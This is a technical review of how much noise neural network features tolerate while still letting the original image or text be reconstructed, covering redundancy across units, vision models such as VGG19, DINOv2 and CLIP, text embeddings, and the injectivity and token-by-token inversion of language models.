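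These are worst cases, and random noise can be much longer than the reach without changing the decoded input. Take a clean feature p and another clean feature q at distance D from it. The noisy vector is closer to q than to p only if the noise's component in the direction from p to q exceeds D/2. That component has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the space has. Suppose d is 10,000 and D is 10σ. The noise then has length about 100σ, which is 20 times the distance to the halfway point, but the chance of decoding to q is only about 1 in 3.5 million.

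With N rival inputs, the chance of an error is at most N times as large as with one, so a gap of about σ√(8 ln N) is enough to keep errors rare. The same calculation applies to tokens in a language model, where the rivals are the other words in the vocabulary. Because the required gap grows so slowly with N, folds in the surface limit deliberately chosen perturbations at a much smaller size than random ones.

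### Directions that the encoder shrinks

A more serious problem is that real encoders do distort their inputs. Suppose the encoder multiplies the k input directions by different factors s₁, s₂, …, sₖ before placing them in the feature space. Inversion has to divide by the same factors, which turns noise of size σ into an error of σ/sᵢ in direction i. The total error has length

σ · √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + … + 1/sₖ²).

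In the earlier example with k = 100 and d = 10,000, the error was 10σ. If the encoder shrinks just one of the 100 directions by a factor of 100, the error rises to about 100σ. This is as long as the noise, so the spare dimensions no longer provide any benefit.

A factor of zero means the encoder has lost the detail. With a small factor, inversion can still recover the detail from the clean feature, but a little noise hides it. A layer can therefore keep nearly all the information about an image and still have a small representation size.

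A comparison by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggests that training for classification makes images harder to reconstruct from a network's features. They trained decoders for AlexNet with its weights fixed, then trained the same combinations again while letting AlexNet's own layers change, which made each combination an autoencoder (a network that learns to encode an image and reconstruct it). The layers have the same sizes in both versions, so the number of dimensions cannot explain any difference. The autoencoder reconstructed images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and its errors were also much lower than the fixed network's in the layers above. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the gap as an estimate of the information AlexNet loses because it is trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them. The gap may also include details that AlexNet has kept but shrunk too far for the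 decoder to use.

In the vision models that Onoo and colleagues tested, layers with more dimensions tended to have larger representation sizes, but the trend weakened in the higher layers. Shrinking would help explain why width alone does not determine size.

### Information spread over many units

Spreading information over many units is a separate source of redundancy, which protects against the loss of units but does not change tolerance to random noise. Consider two encoders that each store one number, a, in 10,000 units. The first puts a into a single unit and leaves the rest at zero, and the second puts a/100 into every unit. Both preserve length, so random noise causes the same decoding error in both. But if someone deletes a random half of the units, the first encoder has an even chance of losing a altogether, while the second still has 5,000 copies. Experimenters test for this kind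 of redundancy by deleting or altering units.

Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the pattern of active units in AlexNet's first fully connected layer is nearly enough to reconstruct the image, and they got a similar result for the second. When they deleted the weakest half of the non-zero activations in either layer and set the rest to equal values, the reconstruction error rose only slightly. It rose substantially when they deleted a random half instead. The information is therefore spread unevenly over many units, and units that respond more strongly seem to matter more.

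In the last layer, which has one output for each of 1,000 classes, deleting the five largest outputs hardly affected the reconstruction. Most of the information about the image was in the small values for classes that the network had not predicted.

The autoencoders, by contrast, were very sensitive to all these changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that the on/off code appears only in networks trained to classify using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some of the damage may have occurred because the decoder was not trained on altered vectors.

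### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested how widely information is spread across units in 30 trained image models. They kept a random subset of the units in a model's penultimate layer, trained a new linear classifier on that subset, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. With 20% of that layer's units in ResNet50, a convolutional network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random subsets of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy, so the useful information was not confined to a few units. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy.

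The table shows the share of units that could be discarded at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. All six models were trained on ImageNet. The test datasets are CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100), Flowers (102) and Pets (37).

| Model | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
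| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Redundancy depends on the task as well as the model. ResNet50 can lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers. Wider layers generally tolerate more deletion, and tests on versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers confirm this. With eight units in that layer, the classifier needed over 90% of them to come close to full accuracy.

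Nanda and colleagues partly explain this by comparing random subsets of a layer's units with principal components, the directions that capture the most variation in the data. Above about 20% of the layer, a random subset did nearly as well as the same number of principal components, so it already captures most of the useful variation. Random mixtures of all the units did clearly worse than random subsets, so the result does not extend to every way of shortening a vector.

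Models also had more diffused redundancy if they were trained on a larger set of images, or on images altered to mislead them. Adding dropout, at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, or a penalty on correlated units made almost no difference. The dropout result does not contradict Dosovitskiy and Brox's, because they reconstructed images from on/off patterns, while Nanda and colleagues predicted classes.

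The difference between those tasks limits what we can conclude from the table. Choosing one of ten classes takes a little over three bits of information, far less than reconstructing a photograph. A subset of units that is enough to classify an image can therefore be useless for reconstructing it. Deleting half the units at random substantially damaged the AlexNet reconstructions.

Removing units also reduces accuracy unevenly across classes, which the average doesn't show. Nanda and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which is zero when all classes do equally well. It rose as they removed units, in every model and dataset, and most of the loss was in a few classes. With ten equally accurate classes, a model could keep 90% of its average accuracy and never recognise one of them.

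### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

One weakness of the method is that the new classifier trained for each subset can adapt to the missing units. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers kept a random subset of the final hidden units, set the rest to zero, and measured the accuracy of the network itself. Above a critical size, a random subset of a wide network performed about as well as a complete network only as wide as the subset. The subset behaved like a copy of the full layer with some independent noise added. *Shannon observables* (2025) tracked redundancy in a digit classifier and found that it generally rose during training, while dependence on particular neurons fell.

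Most of the newer work concerns text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text so that, for example, a search engine can compare it with others. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 26 tasks. When they deleted a random half of the entries, the embeddings kept about 95% of their performance in classification and 90% in retrieval. They then tested whether correlation between entries explained why the loss was so small. Further training made the entries less correlated, but deleting half of them still reduced performance by the same amount.

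Their own explanation is that many entries do harm, so a random deletion removes harmful entries along with useful ones. In the encoder E5-large, which has 1,024 entries, deleting any one of 430 entries raised the average classification score. But no single deletion changed the score, which was about 0.714, by as much as 0.001. With effects that small, some of the 430 may appear harmful only by chance. The evidence is stronger that no single entry matters much.

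Spare dimensions and information spread over many units seem to go together in prompt-based text embeddings. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that embeddings for classification and clustering lost very little performance when cut to under 0.5% of their entries. They also had a lower intrinsic dimension than embeddings for retrieval and similarity judgements, which tolerated less deletion.

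Performance suffers, however, when an embedding has too few entries. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five models kept at least 88% of their retrieval performance with 256 entries, but with 64 entries one model kept 80% and another only 62.5%. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows a more extreme failure on artificial data. The task was to place points so that, for any three, the embedding preserved which of two was closer to the third. With too few dimensions, accuracy fell almost to chance.

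It also matters which part of an encoder's output is removed. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identifies directions in the embeddings of CLIP and similar models that contribute nothing to classification. Removing them had no effect on accuracy, but removing the same number of random directions usually reduced it, sharply in one CLIP model. The effect is even less predictable in language models that generate text. When Takeshita and colleagues shortened the vectors that such models use to choose the next token, performance dropped little on some tasks and severely on others.

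## Images: how depth and architecture change the neighbourhood

Onoo and colleagues ran their noise experiment on four families of vision model, using the same 64 photographs for each. They tested all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19, a convolutional network. In two families of vision transformer, DINOv2 in three sizes and CLIP in two, they tested one layer from each quarter of the depth (for example, layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 of a 12-layer model). The fourth family was a single model, SDXL-VAE, an autoencoder that image generators use to compress pictures. In VGG19, DINOv2 and CLIP, images survived heavy noise in the early layers, but how far into the network this lasted depended on the model.

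### VGG19 layer by layer

VGG19's convolutional layers form five groups, and all the layers in a group have the same dimensions. Between groups, a pooling step keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring responses. Onoo and colleagues tabulate the representation size for the first layer of each group (conv3_1 for the third group).

| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Relative to the image | Measured size | Standard deviation | Linear estimate |
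|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3,211,264 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.024 | 0.80 |
| conv2_1 | 1,605,632 | 11 | 0.78 | 0.046 | 0.73 |
| conv3_1 | 802,816 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 0.093 | 0.63 |
| conv4_1 | 401,408 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| conv5_1 | 100,352 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The last column is a rough calculation and not a result from their paper. It applies the linear formula for spare dimensions, with the strength of the Deep Image Prior taken from the control on raw pixels:

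c = 1 − 1/√(1 + 1.16 · d/150,528).

Here d is the number of entries in the layer, and 150,528 is the number in a 224 × 224 colour image. The factor 1.16 is the ratio of noise variance to image variance at a distance of 0.32, which the prior reaches without any network. The formula assumes that the encoder is linear, that it has the same gain in every image direction, and that the prior removes as much noise at every layer as it does from pixels. VGG19 meets none of these conditions exactly.

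Even so, the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. Any formula that rises with d would get the order right, so the pattern of the errors is more informative. VGG19 tolerates more noise than the formula predicts in the second and third groups, and less in the fourth and fifth. At conv3_1 the measured size corresponds to noise of about 3.6 times the signal, against a prediction of 2.5. At conv5_1 it corresponds to about half the signal, against a prediction of 0.9.

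One possible reason for the surplus is that equal gain is not the best arrangement. Suppose an image has a coarse component with variance 100 and a fine one with variance 1. With equal gain, the features have a total variance of 101, and noise of variance 1 in each direction causes an image error of 2. The experiment scales the noise to the variance of the features, so the tolerance depends on the product of these two figures, 202, which is proportional to the image error at a given correlation distance. If the encoder reduces the variance of the coarse component to 10 and leaves the fine one unchanged, the total variance falls to 11. Decoding then magnifies the noise variance in the coarse component tenfold, so the error for noise of variance 1 is 10 + 1 = 11. The product is now 121, which means the image error is 40% lower at the same correlation distance. Early convolutional filters respond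 mostly to edges, so they plausibly reduce coarse variance in a similar way.

The deficit in the deeper groups is easier to explain. By conv4_1 an image has passed through nine convolutional layers and three pooling steps, which can shrink or discard details. The size also depends on the success threshold. If the reconstruction from the clean feature already differs from the photograph by a pixel distance of 0.12, the size is zero, even if adding a lot of noise to the feature would not make the reconstruction worse. A small size in a deep layer can therefore mean that fine detail has been lost, that noise easily hides it, or both.

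The averages also describe individual images poorly in these layers. At conv4_1, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so at least one image must have reached 0.7 and at least one must have stopped at 0.2 or below. At conv5_1, at least one image must have reached 0.4, although the mean is 0.11. Part of the spread may come from the pixel measure, because a blurred reconstruction still correlates well with a photograph made up of large light and dark areas. In the later layers, neighbourhood size is also associated with whether VGG19 classifies the image correctly.

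### Layers that lose an image despite having room for it

Some loss is expected in VGG19's fifth group, which has fewer entries than the image. But a convolutional network can also lose detail in a layer with more entries than the image. In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) gave ResNet50 a photograph of a Dalmatian and searched for images with the same features. With random, untrained weights, the dog's spots disappeared from these images at the fourth of the network's five stages. That stage's output has over 369,000 entries, while the image, at 299 × 299 pixels, has 268,203.

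The image found by the search matched the target features more closely than a slightly noisy copy of the photograph did. As the search continued, the match improved while the image moved further from the photograph. Badger concludes that many different images have nearly the same features at that depth, which is information loss rather than redundancy.

This could happen because the layers map different images to exactly the same features, or because they amplify some differences between images so much less than others that a search misses them. To distinguish these causes, Badger built purely linear networks for a small picture of 2,523 numbers. With 1,000 or 2,000 units in the first layer, further searching never recovered the picture. With more units than the picture has numbers, the search approached the original, although deeper networks needed more steps.

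Gain was still very uneven when the layers were exactly as wide as the picture. Badger added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the output of such a network and then inverted it exactly. The resulting picture was typically over a million times further from the original than a copy with mild pixel noise was.

Equal width is the worst case for random weights, though. In a random linear layer with k inputs and d outputs, the largest gain is about (√d + √k)/(√d − √k) times the smallest. This ratio is 3 when d is four times k, and it grows without limit as d approaches k. So besides absorbing noise, spare dimensions keep a random layer from shrinking any direction too much.

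Badger also argues that ReLU makes wide layers necessary. With random weights, ReLU sets about half of a layer's outputs to zero, so each layer would have to be twice as wide as the one before. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because a layer only has to distinguish the outputs that the previous layer produces, and these form a surface with no more dimensions than the image.

### Compression and depth in nine convolutional networks

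The important quantity is therefore the number of directions a layer's input actually uses relative to the size of its output. In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues measured this in the nine ImageNet networks whose patches they reconstructed. Their score, R², is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers, so 1 means perfect recovery.

A layer's compression of its input can be measured in two ways. Nominal compression is the number of values in a patch divided by the number of output channels. Effective compression replaces the number of values with the number of principal components that account for 98% of the variance in the patches. Effective compression is roughly the single-layer counterpart of k/d, the inverse of the ratio that determines tolerance to noise in the linear case. Four layers in the second stage of ResNet50 all reduce patches of 1,152 values to 128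 channels, so they have the same nominal compression, but their effective compression varies widely.

| ResNet50 layer | Nominal compression | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Block 2 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Block 3 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Block 4 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Effective compression predicted recoverability better than nominal compression did in every network with enough layers to test. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. Layers with an effective compression below 1 had an R² of almost 1 at any depth.

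Depth predicted R² less consistently. Its rank correlation with R² was −0.28 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, and neither is statistically significant. These networks alternate between layers that narrow and widen the representation. In ResNet50, the widening layers lose almost nothing at any depth, while R² in the narrowing layers starts at 0.84 and falls. In EfficientNet-B0, R² rises from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer whose filters span more than one position.

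In VGG16, however, the correlation with depth is −0.97, stronger than the correlation with effective compression in any of the networks. VGG16 repeats one type of layer throughout, so depth and compression increase together. It is also the network in the study most similar to VGG19, in which Onoo and colleagues measured sizes. The evidence that compression matters more than depth therefore comes mostly from networks built differently from VGG19.

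A larger difference between the two studies is that Spiridonov and colleagues reconstruct each layer's own input from clean features, without adding noise, so their scores don't reflect the harm that shrunken directions cause under noise. The scores also don't measure how much of the original image reached the layer. The last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Layers with random weights, given the same patches, showed almost exactly the same average gap between the two datasets, so the gap comes from the patches and not from the trained filters. The ten-class network probably passes simpler patterns to its deep layers, and simple patterns are easy to preserve.

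### Trained and random weights

On average, training has a small effect on how well layers preserve their input. Spiridonov and colleagues subtracted the R² of a random layer from that of the trained layer in 13 networks, the nine above and four trained on the CIFAR datasets. The mean difference was negative in ten networks and ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In five of the nine ImageNet networks, it was within 0.01 of zero, about as much as the choice of decoder can change it.

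These averages conceal effects that partly cancel. A layer's weights determine which directions of the input it responds to (the singular vectors) and how strongly it amplifies each one (the singular values). Spiridonov and colleagues copied one of these properties at a time from the trained layer into a random one:

- The trained directions raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks.
- The trained gains lowered it in all 13.
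- The trained level of activity, meaning how often each channel is above zero, also lowered it in all 13.

In ResNet50 the three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, and the overall difference was −0.003. So training seems to give filters directions that help reconstruction, while the gains and sparser activity it produces hinder it. Spiridonov and colleagues caution that copying one property shows an association, not a cause, and no single property explained the difference in every network. Uneven gains do more damage when there is noise, so a test with noisy features could show a bigger effect of training than these figures show.

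Badger found a clearer benefit from training, but only in early layers. After training on ImageNet, the first stages of ResNet50 gave sharper reconstructions than they had with random weights, even for a photograph of a Tesla coil, which is not one of ImageNet's classes. The late stages did not improve in the same way. Their reconstructions of the Dalmatian showed a recognisable dog with a different pattern of spots.

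The kind of training mattered too. Badger trained another ResNet50 to assign arbitrary labels to 10,000 images of random noise. Its middle stages preserved photographs less well than those of the untrained network, and the reconstructions looked like the noise it had trained on.

The two sets of results are compatible. Badger searched for whole images in a limited number of steps, and more even gains across many layers help such a search much more than they help a linear decoder for one layer. Badger used only a few pictures and judged many of the results by eye, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

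### Depth without narrowing in vision transformers

All layers of a standard vision transformer have the same number of entries, so the effect of depth can be separated from that of width, which is not possible in VGG19. Onoo and colleagues recovered images accurately from heavily perturbed DINOv2 features in the lower to middle layers, but not throughout the network. A shrinking feature vector cannot explain the later decline, so something else must change with depth, such as the gains, the amount of lost detail or the difficulty of the search.

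The number of entries may not explain the early layers either. For 224 × 224 images, the three sizes of DINOv2 have about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.6 times as many entries per layer as the image, and the linear formula gives distances of 0.37, 0.43 and 0.50. Onoo and colleagues present the transformer results as curves and describe the pattern as similar to VGG19's, where images survived a distance of 0.7. If DINOv2 comes close to 0.7, its early layers tolerate considerably more noise than their number of entries suggests.

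Onoo and colleagues also report that, across all the vision models combined, mid-depth layers with moderate dimensions tend to have larger sizes. VGG19 is an exception, since its tabulated sizes fall steadily from the first layer.

CLIP is useful to compare with DINOv2 because their large versions have nearly the same design. *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage* (2026), which repairs the features of degraded photographs, reports that CLIP has 256 patch vectors of width 1,024. DINOv2's large model has the same number and width. Yet the searches on CLIP produced single-colour failures at layers throughout the network. The average curves still show that CLIP's lower layers tolerate noise, and they might show more tolerance without those failures. Because the architectures are so similar, the contrast with DINOv2 must come mainly from training, either directly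 or through its effect on the search.

*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) provides further evidence that the search is at least partly at fault. It used a diffusion model to help reconstruct 100 ImageNet photographs from the output of CLIP's image encoder. The paper attributes the good results to CLIP retaining more of the original image than classifiers do, though the diffusion model may have supplied some of the detail.

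### What trained decoders recover from late layers

The late layers of DINOv2 also contain more information about the image than a search for exact pixels might suggest. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trained decoders on the outputs of encoders with fixed weights. The reconstructions were as good as or better than those of SD-VAE, an autoencoder built for compressing images, as measured by a Fréchet distance between the sets of original and reconstructed images (lower is better). DINOv2's base model scored 0.49, and its small and large models both scored 0.52. The small model's vectors are half as wide as the base model's, so width made hardly any difference in this range.

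This distance mainly measures how realistic images are, and a realistic image can still have the wrong details. Other work suggests that some detail does become harder to read near the end of the network. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) got better reconstructions from an encoder's last several layers combined than from the last one alone. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) trained linear readouts on DINOv2's layers to predict the geometry of indoor scenes. Predictions of surface orientation were best at layer 18 and predictions of distance at layer 21, and both got worse in later layers. A linear readout can only use information in a simple form, so the final layers may rearrange the geometric information rather than erase it.

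A decoder's tolerance to noise is a separate matter and depends heavily on its training. In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), a decoder trained on clean features produced the best images from clean features but much worse ones when the researchers added noise. Further training on features with random amounts of noise made it much more tolerant, with little loss of quality on clean features.

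SDXL-VAE is the only model on which Onoo and colleagues compared the usual search with the autoencoder's own decoder, which turns the perturbed features into an image in one pass. They used only search for the other vision models, so their comparison of architectures also depends on how well that search works on each one.

### Architecture or training

None of these experiments justifies ranking convolutional networks against transformers. VGG19 learned to classify labelled photographs, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from captions, so each difference in architecture comes with a difference in training. The noise calibration also complicates the comparison, because a transformer adds a component to each patch vector that marks its position in the image. This component contributes to the variance that sets the noise level but gives the readout no information about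 the picture.

Transformers also differ from one another. Rathjens and colleagues trained decoders for four transformer-based models, using clean features. One of them, Swin, resembles a convolutional network because it merges neighbouring patches between stages, halving the total number of entries each time. The other two in the table, ViT and DeiT III, have the same constant-width architecture but were trained differently. The table's errors are for decoders trained end to end, which gave the best or equal-best pixel accuracy.

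| Model and stage | Numbers at that stage | Relative to the image | Mean squared pixel error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, stage 1 | 401,408 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| Swin, stage 2 | 200,704 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Swin, stage 3 | 100,352 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Swin, stage 4 | 50,176 | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| ViT, final layer | 151,296 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| DeiT III, final layer | 151,296 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

Swin's error jumps at the third stage, where the representation becomes smaller than the image. The narrowing may not explain the jump, because that stage also contains 18 of Swin's 24 processing blocks, and ViT ends with almost the same error as Swin's third stage without narrowing. DeiT III differs from ViT only in training, yet its error is about a third lower.

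Other comparisons with a fixed design support the same conclusion. Allakhverdov and colleagues measured an advantage for SigLIP2 over SigLIP, although the two also learned from somewhat different sets of captions. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* reports consistent gains from training tasks that centre on the image itself, and from higher resolution. Keeping the details of an image partly conflicts with making its class easy to read. In the experiments with frozen encoders, MAE, a transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, reached a Fréchet distance of 0.16, well below DINOv2's 0.49, but was much worse at classification, with 68.0% accuracy against 84.5%.

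The training task can also determine which details disappear. Rathjens and colleagues changed the colours of objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from successive stages of ViT and of the object detector DETR. ViT's reconstructions kept the new colours through the last stage. In DETR's reconstructions, a stop sign recoloured green was red again by the decoder stage, and a giraffe recoloured grey came out yellow. When the researchers recoloured whole images, ViT's classification accuracy fell, while DETR detected objects as well as before.

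## Language models: recovering exact tokens from perturbed states

A reconstructed text can match the original exactly because each position holds one token from a finite vocabulary, whereas a reconstructed photograph always differs a little. Onoo and colleagues tested how much noise this exact recovery tolerates in a language model's hidden states, which are a layer's vectors for individual tokens. They used the base version of BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 (OpenAI's model from 2019) and four sizes of OPT (a similar family from Meta). They took 64 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, cut each to at most 256 tokens, and tested one layer from each quarter of a model's depth.

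Recovery varied widely between models. It was near-perfect in the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m (350 million parameters) up to a correlation distance of 0.7, where the noise is about three times as strong as the signal. GPT-2 and some of the other OPT models did worse. At most noise levels, they still recovered far more tokens than guessing would, but guessing is easy to beat because a random guess from GPT-2's vocabulary is right only once in 50,257 attempts.

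Model size does not explain the differences. Onoo and colleagues plotted representation size against the width of the states and vocabulary size, and saw no clear relation with either. GPT-2 Small and BERT both have 12 layers of width 768, but only BERT showed large regions.

### One passage at four depths of BERT

The paper follows one passage, an announcement of a snowboarding event in New Zealand, through four layers of BERT. The table gives the share of wrong tokens at each noise level.

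| Layer | No noise | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.4 | Noise 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 0.4, where the noise is a third stronger than the signal, decoding from the first three layers still recovers almost the whole passage. Most of the few errors in layers 3 and 6 are unrelated words. One, such as "being" or "hardest", appears before "new zealand", probably where BERT's start marker belongs, and another sometimes replaces an apostrophe. At layer 9, many of the wrong words are related to the right ones, such as "previous" for "last", "tenth" for "second" and "tens" for "some". Related words tend to have similar vectors, so they are the most likely to be confused.

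At 0.8, the noise is almost five times as strong as the signal. Layer 0 still yields 43% of the tokens, including the phrase "second consecutive year" among unrelated words. Layer 3 yields 4%, and the deeper layers yield none. As in vision transformers, narrowing cannot explain the decline with depth, because all the layers have the same number of entries. Some of the errors at layer 9 come from the search, which did worse there with no noise than with a little.

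Even a perfect score does not mean that everything in the original text was recovered, because this version of BERT converts capitals to lower case before the first layer. "Black" and "black" therefore have the same clean feature, and no readout can tell them apart.

### How distinct points can have broad regions

Apart from such cases, different texts nearly always have different clean features. Many feature vectors can still decode to one text. Like digital photographs, the possible passages are finite in number (about 10^1148 passages of 256 tokens with BERT's vocabulary), so their clean features are isolated points. Each point can be surrounded by a large region that contains no other clean features and decodes to the same passage.

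Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that clean features are distinct for a large class of language models. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, and every block has at least one attention head (the component that combines information from different positions).
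- Every operation is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. GELU, a common smooth activation function, qualifies. ReLU does not, because its graph has a corner.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts produce different states at their last token, with probability 1.

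In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the last states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same last state. The researchers also show that a gradient descent step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with none, so training does not produce such weights either.

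Someone could still build a collision by hand, such as by giving two tokens the same vector. Of the three families Onoo and colleagues tested, only GPT-2 has the architecture the theorem requires, because BERT's states also depend on later tokens and OPT uses ReLU. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and ordinary gradient descent, but real models store rounded numbers, and developers usually train them with Adam, which rescales each step.

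Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. In early layers, though, the smallest distances among the 100,000 prompts were very small.

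| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between states is nonzero. It gives no lower bound on that distance, so it does not establish how much noise can be tolerated. The distances in the table grow with depth, but this does not mean that deeper layers tolerate more noise as measured by correlation distance. If the states grow in magnitude as fast as the distances between them, a given correlation distance corresponds to proportionally stronger noise, and deeper layers have no advantage.

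### Recovering a text one token at a time

In a decoder-only model, the state at the first position depends only on the first token. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in a procedure called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer:

1. Run each token in the vocabulary through the model as a possible first token, until one produces the observed first state.
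2. Keep that token, and try each possible second token after it in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

Recovering a text of 20 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible texts of that length. In practice, using gradients to choose which tokens to try first reduces the number of trials considerably. The procedure does not work on BERT because its first state depends on the whole passage.

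The procedure also tolerates some error in the states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that two different candidate tokens would produce at a position, given the tokens before it. If the observed state is less than Δ/2 from the correct token's state, it must be more than Δ/2 from any other candidate's state, because that state is at least Δ from the correct one. The correct token's state is therefore always the nearest, whatever the direction of the error.

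This guarantee can be very narrow. With a gap of 0.001, the smallest distance in Llama's first layer, it would cover only errors shorter than 0.0005.

### Why random noise can be much longer

The guarantee has to cover noise that points straight toward the nearest rival, which is the worst case. Random noise has only a small component in that direction, so it can be much longer than the guarantee allows and still leave the token recoverable, as with points on a curved surface. Suppose the states have width 4,096, the gap is 1, and each entry has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, almost 13 times the guaranteed limit of 0.5. Yet the chance that a given rival at distance 1 becomes the nearest candidate is only about 3 in 10 million.

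With 50,000 rivals, all at the minimum distance of 1, the chance of an error is at most 50,000 times as large, or about 1.4%.

| σ | Length of the noise | One rival | 50,000 rivals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.1 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 0.125 | 8.0 | 3 in 100,000 | no useful limit |

Increasing the noise by only a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.125, turns a strong limit on the error rate into no limit at all. The real error rate should be lower than these limits, because most tokens in a vocabulary are much further from the correct token than the nearest other token is. However, the limit applies to each position separately, so the chance of at least one error in a long passage can be higher.

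SIPIT as published would not benefit from this tolerance, because it accepts the first candidate whose state lies within a fixed distance of the observed one. In the example with σ = 0.1, the correct state lies about 6.40 from the observed state, and a rival at distance 1 from the correct state lies about 6.48 from the observed one. Both figures vary by about 0.07 between draws of noise, so no fixed cut-off can separate them reliably. The decoder has to compare all the candidates against the same noisy state and take the nearest. Most of the noise then adds the same amount to every squared distance and cancels out in the comparison.

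Information theory gives a ceiling on the correlation scale. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, an entry whose signal has variance S and whose noise has variance N can carry at most ½ · log₂(1 + S/N) bits. If a readout has to recover b bits per entry, substituting the noise calibration into this formula gives

c ≤ 1 − √(1 − 2^(−2b)).

Identifying one of BERT's 30,522 tokens takes 14.9 bits, and each state has 768 entries, so b is 0.019 and the ceiling is 0.84. No encoder of that width could do better with arbitrary tokens. Real text is partly predictable, so a readout that uses the language's statistical patterns could exceed the ceiling, but the search that Onoo and colleagues use does not draw on them. BERT's lower layers reach 0.7 with hardly any errors. At that level the noise is 3.2 times the signal, compared with 6.1 times at the ceiling.

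The formula also suggests why the width of the states did not seem to matter. The largest OPT model tested has states of width 2,560, more than three times BERT's, but its ceiling is only 0.91. The experiment used noise levels 0.1 apart, so even an ideal encoder would barely show the difference, and other differences between the models could easily hide it.

### Whether GPT-2's small regions come from the search

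GPT-2's poor results could mean that its states tolerate little noise, or that the search often fails to find the best match. Recovery from clean states offers some evidence about which explanation is right, because the theorem and the collision tests indicate that clean states contain enough information to recover the whole text.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 10 of which were random strings. It recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average. HardPrompts, an older method that also uses gradients, took 102 minutes on average and recovered none. Both methods had the same information, so the difference came entirely from how they searched.

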